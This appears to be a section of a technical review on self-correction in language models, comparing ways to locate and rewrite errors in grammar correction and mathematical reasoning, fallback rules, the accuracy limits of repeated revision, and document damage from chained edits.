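Someone collecting training data can discard uncertain cases, which a system answering a user usually can't do. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had a model judge each of its own solutions several times. They kept a solution as a good or bad example only if a large enough share of the verdicts agreed. A stricter threshold made the remaining labels more accurate, and the only loss from discarding solutions was the computation used on them. But a stricter threshold did not always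 improve training. In a second round of training, accuracy on logic puzzles was 43.3% with a threshold of 60% agreement and 42.4% with 80%, although this difference is within the variation between runs.

An agent working through a long task may correct an error on its own if the system leaves it alone. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that was looking up a flight and typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the field for the departure city. The agent recognised the problem one step later and went back to the airline's page to continue. A gate that intervened at the first mistake would have interrupted the agent when it was about to recover.

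For such an agent, the precision formula should use the amount by which intervention improves the chance of recovery. If an error has a 30% chance of being fixed with intervention and a 20% chance without it, the benefit is only 10 percentage points. With d = 0.1, this raises the required precision from 25% to 50%. Waiting also takes time and computation, and in some tasks the agent may meanwhile take a step it cannot undo, such as paying for the wrong flight. A gate for agents should therefore depend on both the agent's next action and the probability that the flag is right.

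## Rewriting once the error is located

After the gate lets a flagged answer through, a rewriter has to produce a better one. It may receive the whole text with a few words marked, the text with those words removed, only the steps before the mistake, or a written comment. The form of this input determines how much of the original can change and whether the rewriter can recover from a wrong flag.

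### Four ways to hand over a location

The bakery solution gives 168 − 126 as 48 in step 3. A detector could pass this on in several ways:

| Form | What the rewriter receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| **Tagged span** | The whole solution, with the 48 in step 3 marked | New text for the marked span |
| **Masked words** | The solution with a blank in place of that 48 | Text for the blank |
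| **Restart point** | The problem and steps 1 and 2 | Everything from step 3 on |
| **Hint or critique** | The whole solution and a note such as "check step 3" | A complete new solution |

Tags and blanks work well for grammar, where the words after an error can usually stay as they are. In the bakery solution, these methods would leave steps 4 and 5 unchanged, although both depend on the 48. A restart point avoids this problem, and the model doesn't need to be told that it made a mistake. With a hint, the wrong solution is still in the model's context, and the model can ignore the hint.

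Blanking out words can remove information that the rewriter needs. In *Towards Minimal Supervision BERT-based Grammar Error Correction*, Li, Anastasopoulos and Black (2020) gave the true location of each error to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. When they blanked out the misspelled word in a learner's phrase "to recomend you to visit", BERT filled in "allow". It also turned "a bus number 8, in front of the hotel" into "a small parking station, in front of the hotel". Both results are fluent but change the writer's meaning. In a word-by-word count over 3,585 single errors, BERT's first guess for a single blank matched a word of the human correction 37% of the time, and one of its top five guesses did 55% of the time.

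### Rewriting only the marked words

Tagging marks an error without removing the original words. *Improving the Efficiency of Grammatical Error Correction* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2020) used tags mainly to save time. A conventional neural corrector rewrites the whole sentence token by token, mostly copying words that were already right.

One system uses two models, a detector and a corrector. The detector labels every token as correct or as part of an error in one fast pass. If it finds no errors, the sentence stays as it is. Otherwise the system puts tags around the faulty spans, and the corrector reads the whole tagged sentence but writes only the replacements. In "Above all, life is more important than secret", the detector marked "than secret" and the corrector wrote "than a secret".

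The table compares three versions on the 1,312 sentences of the CoNLL-2014 test, processed one at a time. Scores are in percent.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewrite every sentence** | 363 | 64.9 | 26.6 | 50.4 |
| **Rewrite flagged sentences in full** | 284 | 67.0 | 25.1 | 50.2 |
| **Rewrite only the flagged spans** | 137 | 66.0 | 24.7 | 49.5 |

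The detector flagged 872 sentences, so skipping the others saved some time. Writing only the spans saved more, because the corrector generated almost two thirds fewer tokens for the flagged sentences. The system still took just under half as long as full rewriting when it processed 32 sentences at once. Its F0.5 was slightly lower than that of full rewriting on this test but higher on BEA-2019, at 55.7 compared with 53.2.

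A detector's mistake can carry over into the correction in three ways. If the detector misses an error, the corrector cannot fix it. If the detector marks the wrong words, the corrector may be unable to write a good sentence. In "She is good in chess", a tag around "good" alone would let the corrector produce "She is good at in chess" but not remove "in". And if the detector marks correct words, the corrector has to copy them back unchanged.

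A corrector trained only on true errors would not be given a correct span flagged by mistake until it was in use. Chen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on randomly chosen spans, which might contain an error, part of one, or none. The corrector learned to rewrite a span when necessary and otherwise copy it unchanged.

This may be why the system was not very sensitive to the detector's threshold. When Chen and colleagues lowered the probability needed for a flag from 0.7 to 0.2, recall rose from 21.7% to 27.4%, while precision fell only from 67.0% to 62.4%. If the corrector had changed everything it received, the extra flags would probably have lowered precision more. However, they did not compare this corrector with one trained only on true errors, so the benefit of the random spans is uncertain.

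### A corrector that can overrule the detector

Li and Wang measured the effect of this kind of training in *Detection-Correction Structure via General Language Model for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024). Their system, DeCoGLM, uses one model with 335 million parameters for both detection and correction. It first labels each token as "keep", "error" or "insert". A template then replaces each run of "error" tokens with a blank and adds a blank wherever a word seems to be missing.

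Unlike BERT in the museum example, the corrector receives the original sentence as well as the version with blanks. If the detector flags "in" in the chess sentence, the corrector can fill the blank with "at". If the detector wrongly flags "chess", the corrector can write "chess" again. If the detector marks a missing word where there is none, the corrector can leave the blank empty.

With this safety net, the system can tolerate more false alarms from the detector. Li and Wang trained the detector to favour recall by giving "error" and "insert" labels twice the weight of "keep". On English development data, this gave a slightly better F0.5 than equal, triple or quadruple weights. The best weight differed between two Chinese datasets, so doubling is not always best.

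A separate "delete" label would stop the corrector from restoring words wrongly marked for deletion, because the template would already have dropped them. When Li and Wang added such a label, F0.5 fell by about one point on both English tests.

They also trained the model in two stages. In the first, the blanks always marked real errors, so the model learned to change whatever was blanked out. They then ran this model on the training sentences and collected its detections, including the mistakes. In the second stage, the model trained on both these detections and the true labels. The table gives results on BEA-2019 in percent.

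| Training | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True error locations only** | 69.0 | 71.0 | 69.4 |
| **Plus the detector's own results** | 72.8 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| **Plus stricter thresholds for flags** | 77.4 | 64.6 | 74.4 |

The second stage raised precision with little loss of recall. Stricter thresholds raised precision further but lowered recall by nearly five points, so part of the resulting gain in F0.5 comes from making fewer edits. The second stage helped even more without earlier training on artificial errors, raising precision from 66% to 72% with almost no loss of recall.

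Locations also helped a general language model. When Li and Wang added the version with blanks to GPT-4's prompt for correcting the BEA-2019 sentences, its precision rose from 56% to 65% and its recall fell only from 70% to 69%. Most models in Karpo and Chernodub's tests got a worse tradeoff between precision and recall from a general instruction to make minimal edits. The blanks raised GPT-4's F0.5 from 11 to 23 on one Chinese test but lowered it from 34 to 32 on another.

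### Restarting from the mistake

In a chain of reasoning, a correction usually changes everything that follows. Tyen and colleagues therefore tested correction by cutting the trace off before its first mistake and letting PaLM 2, the model that had written it, continue from there:

1. The model writes a trace at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most probable next token.
2. The experimenters look up the first mistake in the labels of BIG-Bench Mistake. If there is none, they leave the trace alone.
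3. If there is one, the model receives the original prompt and the steps before the mistake, and writes the next step again at temperature 1, which allows less probable tokens.
4. Because the new step is often identical to the old one, the model gets up to eight attempts to write a different one.
5. The model completes the trace from the new step at temperature 0.

The prompt never mentions a mistake. As a control, the experimenters repeated the procedure with randomly chosen locations. The table shows the recovery and harm rates in percent.

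| Task | Recovery, true location | Recovery, random location | Harm, true location | Harm, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word sorting** | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| **Tracking objects** | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| **Logical deduction** | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| **Arithmetic** | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| **Brackets** | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Restarting from the true error location fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting from a random one, but most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. Even with true locations, restarting also made some right answers wrong, because a trace can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.

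Whether restarting raises accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. On the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would fall to 92.8%. The second figure is uncertain because it depends on a harm rate of 6.7%, based on only 3 broken answers out of 45, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%. A model that is right 99% of the time would probably also have fewer hidden mistakes in its correct traces.

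Since a real detector makes mistakes, Tyen and colleagues also simulated detectors of varying accuracy. For a 60% accurate detector, they used the true error location in 60% of cases and a random wrong one in the rest. On most tasks, the recovery rate exceeded the harm rate once the detector was about 60 to 70% accurate.

This threshold applies to a model that gets half its answers right, because equal recovery and harm rates cancel out only at that accuracy. A model that starts at 90% needs a recovery rate nine times its harm rate to break even, and even with the true locations, the ratio was lower than that on four of the five tasks. The threshold is also rough because even random locations had a higher recovery rate than harm rate on three tasks in the table. Random choices sometimes hit the true mistake, which the simulated detector's errors never did, but this may not explain the whole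 difference.

### How much of the trace to keep

If a model restarts from a point after its first mistake, the mistake stays in the text it builds on. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta and colleagues had models mark the first wrong thought in their own traces and then continue from the thought before it. Models reached the right answer 2 to 4 times as often when they restarted from a prefix without errors as when the prefix still contained one. In one example, the model first marked a thought that came after the mistake, and the restart failed. On the next round it marked the thought containing the mistake and solved the problem.

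Three other language models judged which prefixes were clean, so some labels may be wrong. The comparison also mixes different problems. A model may find its mistakes more easily on problems it is also more likely to solve on a second attempt, in which case the clean prefix would explain only part of the difference.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* describes a test that avoids this second problem by comparing different cuts of the same trace. The experimenters took wrong solutions by Qwen3-4B to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and cut each at ten evenly spaced points. From every cut, the model wrote 16 continuations with no added instructions. In the traces the paper plots, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but the success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low after it. The difficulty of the math problem cannot explain this drop, because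 it is the same at every cut.

These results favour restarting early when the location is uncertain, even though the model then has to redo some correct steps.

### Pointing at the error and asking again

A hint about where the error is leaves the whole wrong solution in the prompt. Min and colleagues tested such hints with TokenHD, their token-level detector, on MATH-500 problems that GPT-4o mini had answered wrongly. In all four conditions, the model was told that its answer was wrong and had up to three attempts to correct it. In three of them, the prompt also marked the paragraph or the exact words suspected to be wrong. The oracle hints used the error spans in the reference labels.

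| Hint | Fixed on the first attempt | Fixed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| **TokenHD, whole paragraphs** | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| **TokenHD, exact words** | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| **Oracle, exact words** | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Exact error locations helped most on the first attempt. After three attempts, the oracle hints had added only 3.4 percentage points over no hints, and about 80% of the answers were still wrong. TokenHD reached 98% of the oracle's result, which Min and colleagues emphasise, but the version without hints reached 83% of it. The published percentages all fit a sample of 236 wrong answers. If that was the sample size, TokenHD's markers led to 7 more corrections than no hints, and the oracle hints led to one more than TokenHD's markers.

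Writing new solutions worked better than reworking the old one. In a separate test on MATH-500 problems that had been answered wrongly, GPT-4o mini wrote ten new solutions for each. Taking the most common answer gave the right result 25.8% of the time, and using TokenHD to choose the solution raised this to 35.2%. The comparison is not entirely fair, since ten solutions take more computation than three attempts at correction. But if the goal is a right answer rather than a small edit, this option is worth testing before building a system around hints.

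Pointing out individual calculations had a similarly small effect in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). A small classifier that read the model's internal activations flagged 200 steps in solutions to GSM8K problems, and 178 of those steps were wrong. When the experimenters prompted the model again at the flagged steps, it corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors, or about 21. It left nearly all of the 22 correct steps that had been flagged by mistake unchanged, so the false flags did little harm.

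A hint can also identify the kind of mistake. *MMErroR* (2026) tested this on 200 questions about images. Showing models a faulty chain of reasoning barely changed their accuracy compared with asking the question alone. Marking the faulty step helped every model modestly, and naming the type of error helped most, especially for the strongest models. This fits research on human writers, which distinguishes detecting a fault from diagnosing it, since a diagnosis lets the writer revise that particular fault. In practice, though, a system would first have to diagnose the error correctly.

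Written feedback can contain still more information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. On natural conversations, the comment raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. On examples with artificially added faults, the share rose from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. A user may know things that the model cannot work out, such as the purpose of the request, so the comparison measures more than the value of locating an error.

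Even detailed and accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a correction. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models tried to solve problems, and a second model with access to nearly complete correct answers commented on each failed attempt. The solving models improved over repeated attempts but still didn't make full use of the comments. The experimenters ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the data as causes.

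### Knowing only that the answer is wrong

In July 2026, Tao and colleagues published the strongest evidence that finding errors isn't the only obstacle. They gave people and language models the same questions, then showed them an earlier answer with its explanation and let them keep or change the answer. The main task, MalAlgoQA, has 709 multiple-choice questions. Each shows a mathematics problem and a selected answer, which may be wrong, and asks which of four lines of reasoning would lead to that answer.

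The human participants, who were crowdworkers rather than experts, improved on average from 83% to 88% when they revised their own answers. The five models hardly changed or got slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, while GPT-4o fell from 80.1% to 78.7%. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, fell by 0.4 and 1.1 points.

The models did show some ability to detect their errors. They revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, depending on the model. Revision can still fail to improve accuracy. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right, then changes 20% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones, a ratio of 5 to 1. It changes 40 wrong answers and 32 right ones. All 32 become wrong, because each question has only one right option. If the model picks at random among the other three options for the 40 wrong answers, it fixes about 13, and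 accuracy falls from 80% to about 78%. To break even, it would have to fix 32 of the 40.

To test correction alone, Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its answer was right or wrong, without revealing the right option. A model that dropped its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o matched the guessing rate at 33.4%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed only about 17%.

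The misunderstanding that leads a model to choose one wrong option may also lead it to rank another wrong option above the right one. The model may also repeat its first answer despite the message. The two weakest results therefore don't show that these models have less knowledge than a random guesser. The message was more useful for protecting right answers, since the models kept 97 to 99.9% of the answers they were told were right.

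People also did better than the models at revising their guesses of the star rating that went with a film review, a task with no single correct line of reasoning. Revision reduced people's average squared error by 18% but increased every model's, by 5 to 29%. The models changed their wrong ratings hardly more often than their right ones. The prompt caused some of the increase in error because it asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. A neutral prompt that asked for changes only where the model found a specific error made the increase smaller but did not eliminate it.

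Tao and colleagues conclude that revision without outside information is better understood as generating a new answer than as correcting an old one. On MalAlgoQA, most models did about equally well on their second attempt whether or not they saw their first answer. The researchers report that no model did significantly better when it saw its first answer, but in their own results for a test of reasoning about time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 53.0% to 54.8%, a statistically significant difference.

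Their theoretical argument also overlooks that a real model doesn't extract everything from a question on the first attempt, so further work can help it. They reason that reading a model's own answer cannot reduce uncertainty, because the answer contains no information about the truth beyond what was already in the question. This would be decisive for a perfect reasoner. But someone who checks 17 × 23 by a second method may still catch a mistake, despite learning nothing that wasn't in the original problem.

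### Hints that a model gives itself

Yin Li tested detection, correction and location hints on the same wrong answers. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Each model then judged whether its wrong solutions were correct, tried to fix them, and tried again with a hint about which step contained the error. The hints came from the model itself, so many may have misidentified the step containing the error.

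| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-Chat** | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

Location hints clearly hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which made roughly half as many corrections with them. The study's abstract states that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed 8 of 30 wrong answers with hints and only 5 without. With so few answers, the increase could be chance, but it is not evidence of harm.

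Claude 3 Haiku detected only 15 of its wrong answers yet fixed 43, so at least 28 of the fixes were for solutions it had labelled correct in the separate detection test. It probably solved many of these problems again without finding the mistake. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its wrong answers but fixed 27%. Li concludes that detection and correction are largely independent abilities.

The detection figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Li tested detection only on wrong answers. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100%, so GPT-3.5's score may reflect an ability to spot errors or just a tendency to reject solutions. The study also can't show how many right answers the models would have made wrong, because they didn't revise any.

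Li suggests that DeepSeek-Chat's correction rate was low because stronger models make deeper errors, which is plausible but poorly supported. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of 30 errors, and its true rate could easily be as high as that of the other two models. The models also classified their own errors as mistakes in calculation, logic or setup. DeepSeek-Chat's published shares of 22%, 33% and 44% can't come from 30 errors but could come from 9, 18 or 27, so some of its errors probably went unclassified.

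### Why the results differ

These experiments gave the models different signals and different ways to use them. The table compares the four that report how many wrong answers the models fixed.

| Experiment | What the model received | Wrong text still visible | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tyen and colleagues** | The steps before the true mistake | No | 18–44% |
| **Min and colleagues** | "Wrong", plus marked errors | Yes | 19–20% |
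| **Tao and colleagues** | "Wrong" | Yes | 17–41% |
| **Li** | A step that the model itself had picked | Yes | 13–27% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and number of attempts also differ. For example, telling a model that its answer is wrong helps much more on a question with four options, where three remain, than on an open mathematics problem, where it rules out only one number. Knowing the location of an error does not show the model what to write instead. Naming the type of error or explaining it can narrow down the correction, which is consistent with the larger gains from such comments.

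The accuracy of the error locations probably explains much of the conflict between Tyen's and Li's results. Tyen and colleagues supplied the true locations. In their separate test of error finding, GPT-3.5 answered correctly for only 10 to 15% of traces. If it did as badly on Li's problems, most of its hints were wrong. A wrong hint can be worse than none, because it directs the model to a correct step when it might otherwise have solved the whole problem again.

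Samanta and colleagues point out that continuing from a correct prefix requires only the abilities that the model used to write its first solution. Rethinking also requires the model to reject an argument that it wrote and that is still in its prompt. The better results from new solutions in the test with GPT-4o mini are consistent with this difference, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Isolating it would require giving a model the same true error location twice, once as a restart point and once as a hint.

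Finally, restarting should work best on slips, mistakes that the model would usually avoid on another attempt. Such slips may be common. When researchers turned the errors that GPT-6 Astra had marked into short separate questions, the models that had made the errors usually answered correctly. But for about 44% of the problems that GPT-4o mini had first answered wrongly, all ten of its new solutions were also wrong. And if a model misreads the bakery problem in its first step, there are no correct steps to keep, so restarting means solving the whole problem again, and the model may misread it the same way.

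## Accepting, undoing and repeating revisions

The system can check a revision after the rewriter has produced it and still reject it. Unlike a gate, this check comes too late to save the computation spent on the revision, but it can compare the two finished versions and focus on where they differ.

In the first section's example of 100 problems, the rewriter fixed 8 wrong answers and broke 6 right ones, which raised accuracy from 80% to 82%. If a check kept 7 of the 8 fixes and only 2 of the 6 broken answers, and restored the original answer in the other cases, accuracy would rise to 85%. Recovery would fall from 40% to 35%, but harm would fall from 7.5% to 2.5%.

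The check can also be wrong, so none of the designs below relies only on asking a model which of two versions is better.

### Keeping the edits that recur

A grammar corrector can accept part of a revision, because many edits in a sentence don't depend on one another. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, use this to reduce overcorrection without any training:

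1. One language model corrects the same sentence eight times, with enough randomness that the results vary.
2. ERRANT or a similar tool extracts the edits from each version.
3. A program counts how many of the eight versions contain each edit.
4. The program applies the edits that reach a threshold to the original sentence and drops the rest.

Real corrections should recur across a model's revisions of the same text more often than stylistic changes, because there are fewer ways to repair a missing article than to polish a sentence. Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 8B's edits were more likely to match the reference when they appeared in more of its eight versions.

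Goto and colleagues chose the threshold for each model and dataset on development data. The table compares voting with a single correction on BEA-2019 and on CWEB-G, a set of web texts with few errors. Scores are in percent.

| Model and test set | Votes needed | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B, CWEB-G** | 8 of 8 | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 | 33.0 → 42.7 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, CWEB-G** | 8 of 8 | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |
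| **Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019** | 8 of 8 | 58.4 → 65.0 | 64.4 → 60.3 | 59.5 → 64.0 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, BEA-2019** | 6 of 8 | 52.3 → 66.9 | 61.6 → 51.5 | 54.0 → 63.1 |
| **Qwen3-8B, BEA-2019** | 7 of 8 | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 | 56.3 → 68.7 |

Generating eight corrections takes about eight times as much computation as generating one, so it is fairer to compare voting on separate edits with another method that also uses eight samples. When Goto and colleagues picked the complete version that agreed best with the others, Qwen3-8B scored 66.2 on BEA-2019, and voting on separate edits added only 2.5 points. For Gemma and Llama, picking a complete version did slightly worse than a single correction. Picking a complete version can't avoid needless changes if all eight versions contain at least one.

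Some of the gain has little to do with grammar. In one example, Llama corrected the sentence and then kept writing, starting with a new input sentence of its own. Such text rarely recurs word for word, so a threshold of two votes was enough to remove it.

Voting lowered F0.5 for all three models on a set of German learner texts, from 55.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-8B. This may be because the texts needed many corrections. The German references change 2.8 words per sentence on average, while the Ukrainian references change about one, and voting improved all three models on Ukrainian. However, this doesn't explain the Czech results, where the references change 2.3 words per sentence and voting still helped.

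The threshold also affects whether the accepted edits fit together. Suppose five of eight versions change "Social network plays a role" to "Social networks play a role", and the other three change it to "A social network plays a role". With a threshold of three, every edit is accepted and the result is "A social networks play a role". With a threshold of five or more, any two accepted edits must appear together in at least one version, because five and five add up to more than eight. A wrong edit that the model makes every time will pass any threshold.

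### Overcorrecting first and filtering afterwards

Voting can only remove edits, so it usually lowers recall. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, raise recall first. Their system, PoCO, instructs GPT-3.5 to correct a sentence and "find as many errors as you can". A much smaller model, T5-large with 770 million parameters, then writes the final version from the original and overcorrected sentences.

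T5 learns from two kinds of target. One is the human correction. The other, the "recovered target", keeps only those of GPT-3.5's edits that match the human correction and restores the original words everywhere else. Suppose a learner writes "She is good in chess and play every days", and GPT-3.5 changes this to "She is great at chess and plays daily". The two targets would be:

- **Human correction:** She is good at chess and plays every day.
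- **Recovered target:** She is good at chess and plays every days.

The recovered target teaches the model to undo "great" and "daily", but it leaves "every days" uncorrected. Training on it alone should therefore raise precision and lower recall, as it did on the BEA-2019 test set:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5's overcorrection** | 51.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| **Filter trained on human corrections** | 73.9 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
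| **Filter trained on recovered targets** | 78.2 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| **Filter trained on both** | 78.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

The best filter added 26 points of precision and lost fewer than 2 points of recall. It can also correct errors that GPT-3.5 missed. Much of its performance comes from T5. In tests by Goto and colleagues, a T5 model of about the same size reached 76.9% precision and 62.3% recall without any overcorrected input. The overcorrection step's main contribution is probably about 5 points of recall, although the two models' training may have differed in other ways.

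On CoNLL-2014, PoCO scored an F0.5 of 65.1, below the 67.8 of the best small model in the comparison. PoCO had higher recall than that model, which fits its purpose.

Park and colleagues also tried prompted language models as the filter. They gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo the original sentence, the overcorrected one and a more cautious correction, with every difference tagged. Recall rose but precision fell, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. A prompted model that overcorrects when it writes may also overcorrect when asked to undo overcorrection, so a developer without training data has more reason to try voting.

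### Falling back to the first answer

Edits to a reasoning trace depend on one another, so a system usually has to accept or reject a revised solution as a whole. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, the cycle of checking for errors, locating them and restarting can end in three ways, and Samanta and colleagues measured what happened in each case.

| How the loop ended | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
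|---|---|---|
| **The check approved the answer** | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| **The check found the answer wrong, but the model could not locate an error** | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| **The rounds ran out** | 77.4% | 5.4% |

Samanta and colleagues keep a revision only if a check approves it. They return the first answer in two cases. In the first, the check rejects an answer but the model that ran the check finds no faulty step in it, so the rejection may well be a false alarm. In the second, the rounds run out after the check has rejected every version, and by then a right first answer has been through many restarts.

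The rates strongly support this rule. When the model cannot locate an error, returning the first answer is better if more than about 4% of the first answers in that group were right. When the rounds run out, the threshold is about 7%. The 2.5% for approved answers is less reassuring than it looks, because this group includes answers that the check approved immediately, so no revision could have broken them.

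Most of the benefit comes from preventing damage. The table gives the number of AIME problems solved, out of 100, for the four largest models with complete results.

| Model | First answers | Keep the last revision | Fall back to the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 61 | 30 | 63 |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 41 | 38 | 42 |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 65 | 46 | 67 |

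Without the fallback, GPT-OSS 20B lost half of its correct answers when it revised them. With the fallback, it solved two more problems than it had before revising. Samanta and colleagues compare their system with ordinary traces, with which GPT-OSS 20B solved only 21 problems, so nearly all of its gain on AIME came from writing one thought at a time rather than from revising. The fallback did not help Qwen 2.5 32B. If the published first answers come from the same run, wrong revisions of right answers must have passed the check, and a fallback cannot undo those.

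### Where repeated revision leads

Many systems revise more than once, on the assumption that further rounds will fix errors left by the first. Liu and Meng model repeated revision with two states, correct and incorrect. In each round, incorrect answers become correct at a constant recovery rate *c*, and correct answers become incorrect at a constant harm rate *h*.

If *a*ₜ is accuracy after round *t*, the right answers after the next round are those that stayed right plus those that became right:

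*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*ₜ)*c* = *c* + (1 − *c* − *h*)*a*ₜ

Accuracy stops changing when the two sides are equal, which happens at *a*\* = *c*/(*c* + *h*). Subtracting *a*\* from both sides shows how the gap shrinks:

*a*ₜ₊₁ − *a*\* = (1 − *c* − *h*)(*a*ₜ − *a*\*)

After *t* rounds, the starting gap has therefore been multiplied by (1 − *c* − *h*)ᵗ. Unless *c* and *h* are both 0 or both 1, the gap shrinks towards zero, so accuracy approaches *a*\* from any starting point. With *c* = 0.35 and *h* = 0.19, the limit is 0.35/0.54, or about 65%, and each round removes 54% of the remaining gap.

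| Starting accuracy | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 53.4% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| **80%** | 71.8% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 64.8% |

The limit equals the break-even accuracy for a single round, since both are the accuracy at which fixes and breakages cancel out. A model that starts above this limit loses accuracy in every round. With an oracle that protects every right answer, *h* is zero and accuracy tends to 100% for any positive *c*, which is one reason repetition looks so attractive in oracle experiments.

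Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured curves, and changing the starting accuracy barely affected the final accuracy. They call the limit an upper bound, but it is a lower bound for a model that starts above it.

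### Why the rates change from round to round

The experiments by Yang and colleagues suited the mathematical model well because they repeated the question in every round, showed the language model only its latest answer, and used no gate to choose which answers to revise. Their derivation starts with separate rates for each question, and constant rates for a whole dataset are an added assumption.

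That assumption can fail because revision fixes the easy errors first. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, of which only 50 are fixable, and each round fixes 60% of the fixable ones that remain. The first round fixes 30 answers, a recovery rate of 30%. Only 20 of the remaining 70 are fixable, so the second round fixes 12, or 17%. A forecast based on the first round's rate would be much too high.

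Program repair shows a similar pattern. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to ten attempts to repair their own programs, and 53% of the total improvement in tests passed came on the first attempt. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if another of the model's initial programs for the same task had passed. Among the programs that never recovered, 38% stayed the same through all ten attempts when the model received only a critique, compared with 49% when it also received the history of its attempts.

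Harm can also change as revision repeats. Samanta and colleagues found that the check's specificity fell and its recall rose the longer an answer stayed in the loop. They describe this as a collapse in the models' ability to recognize correct answers. But specificity can fall even if the check doesn't get worse, because the loop removes the correct answers that the check recognizes.

For example, suppose a check passes 95% of 900 right answers but only 5% of another 100 right answers. Its specificity in the first round is 86%, and it flags 45 answers from the large group and 95 from the small one. If the rewriter keeps all 140 correct, the same check passes about 48 of them in the next round, a specificity of 34%. The other 92 go back to the rewriter, which has another chance to make them wrong. A single harm rate measured on all the first answers would not show this repeated risk.

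The constant-rate model can therefore be misleading even when harm is rare. In tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had a recovery rate of about 9% and a harm rate of about 0.5%, which imply an accuracy limit near 95%. Even if those rates stayed constant, Gemini would need about seven rounds to get halfway to that limit from its starting accuracy of 81%. If the remaining errors get harder to fix, it may never come close.

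### Damage that builds up in documents and code

If a revision makes a correct answer to a mathematics problem wrong, a later revision can fix it because the model still has the problem to work from. Content removed from a document may not be recoverable this way. If a model drops a line from an accounting ledger and the next request includes only the new version, the model no longer has the information needed to restore the line.

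Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such losses with pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one task, a model splits a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. The experiment chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on real documents from 52 fields. A program for each field compared the result's contents with the original's, ignoring harmless differences such as 200 g and 0.2 kg.

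All 19 models damaged the documents. The table shows the average similarity to the original in percent, and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered similarity by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
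| **GPT-5.4** | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| **GPT-4o** | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Average scores fell smoothly, but the scores of individual documents fell in sudden drops. Models often completed one round trip almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a later one. These large losses accounted for at least 80% of the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which readers are less likely to notice.

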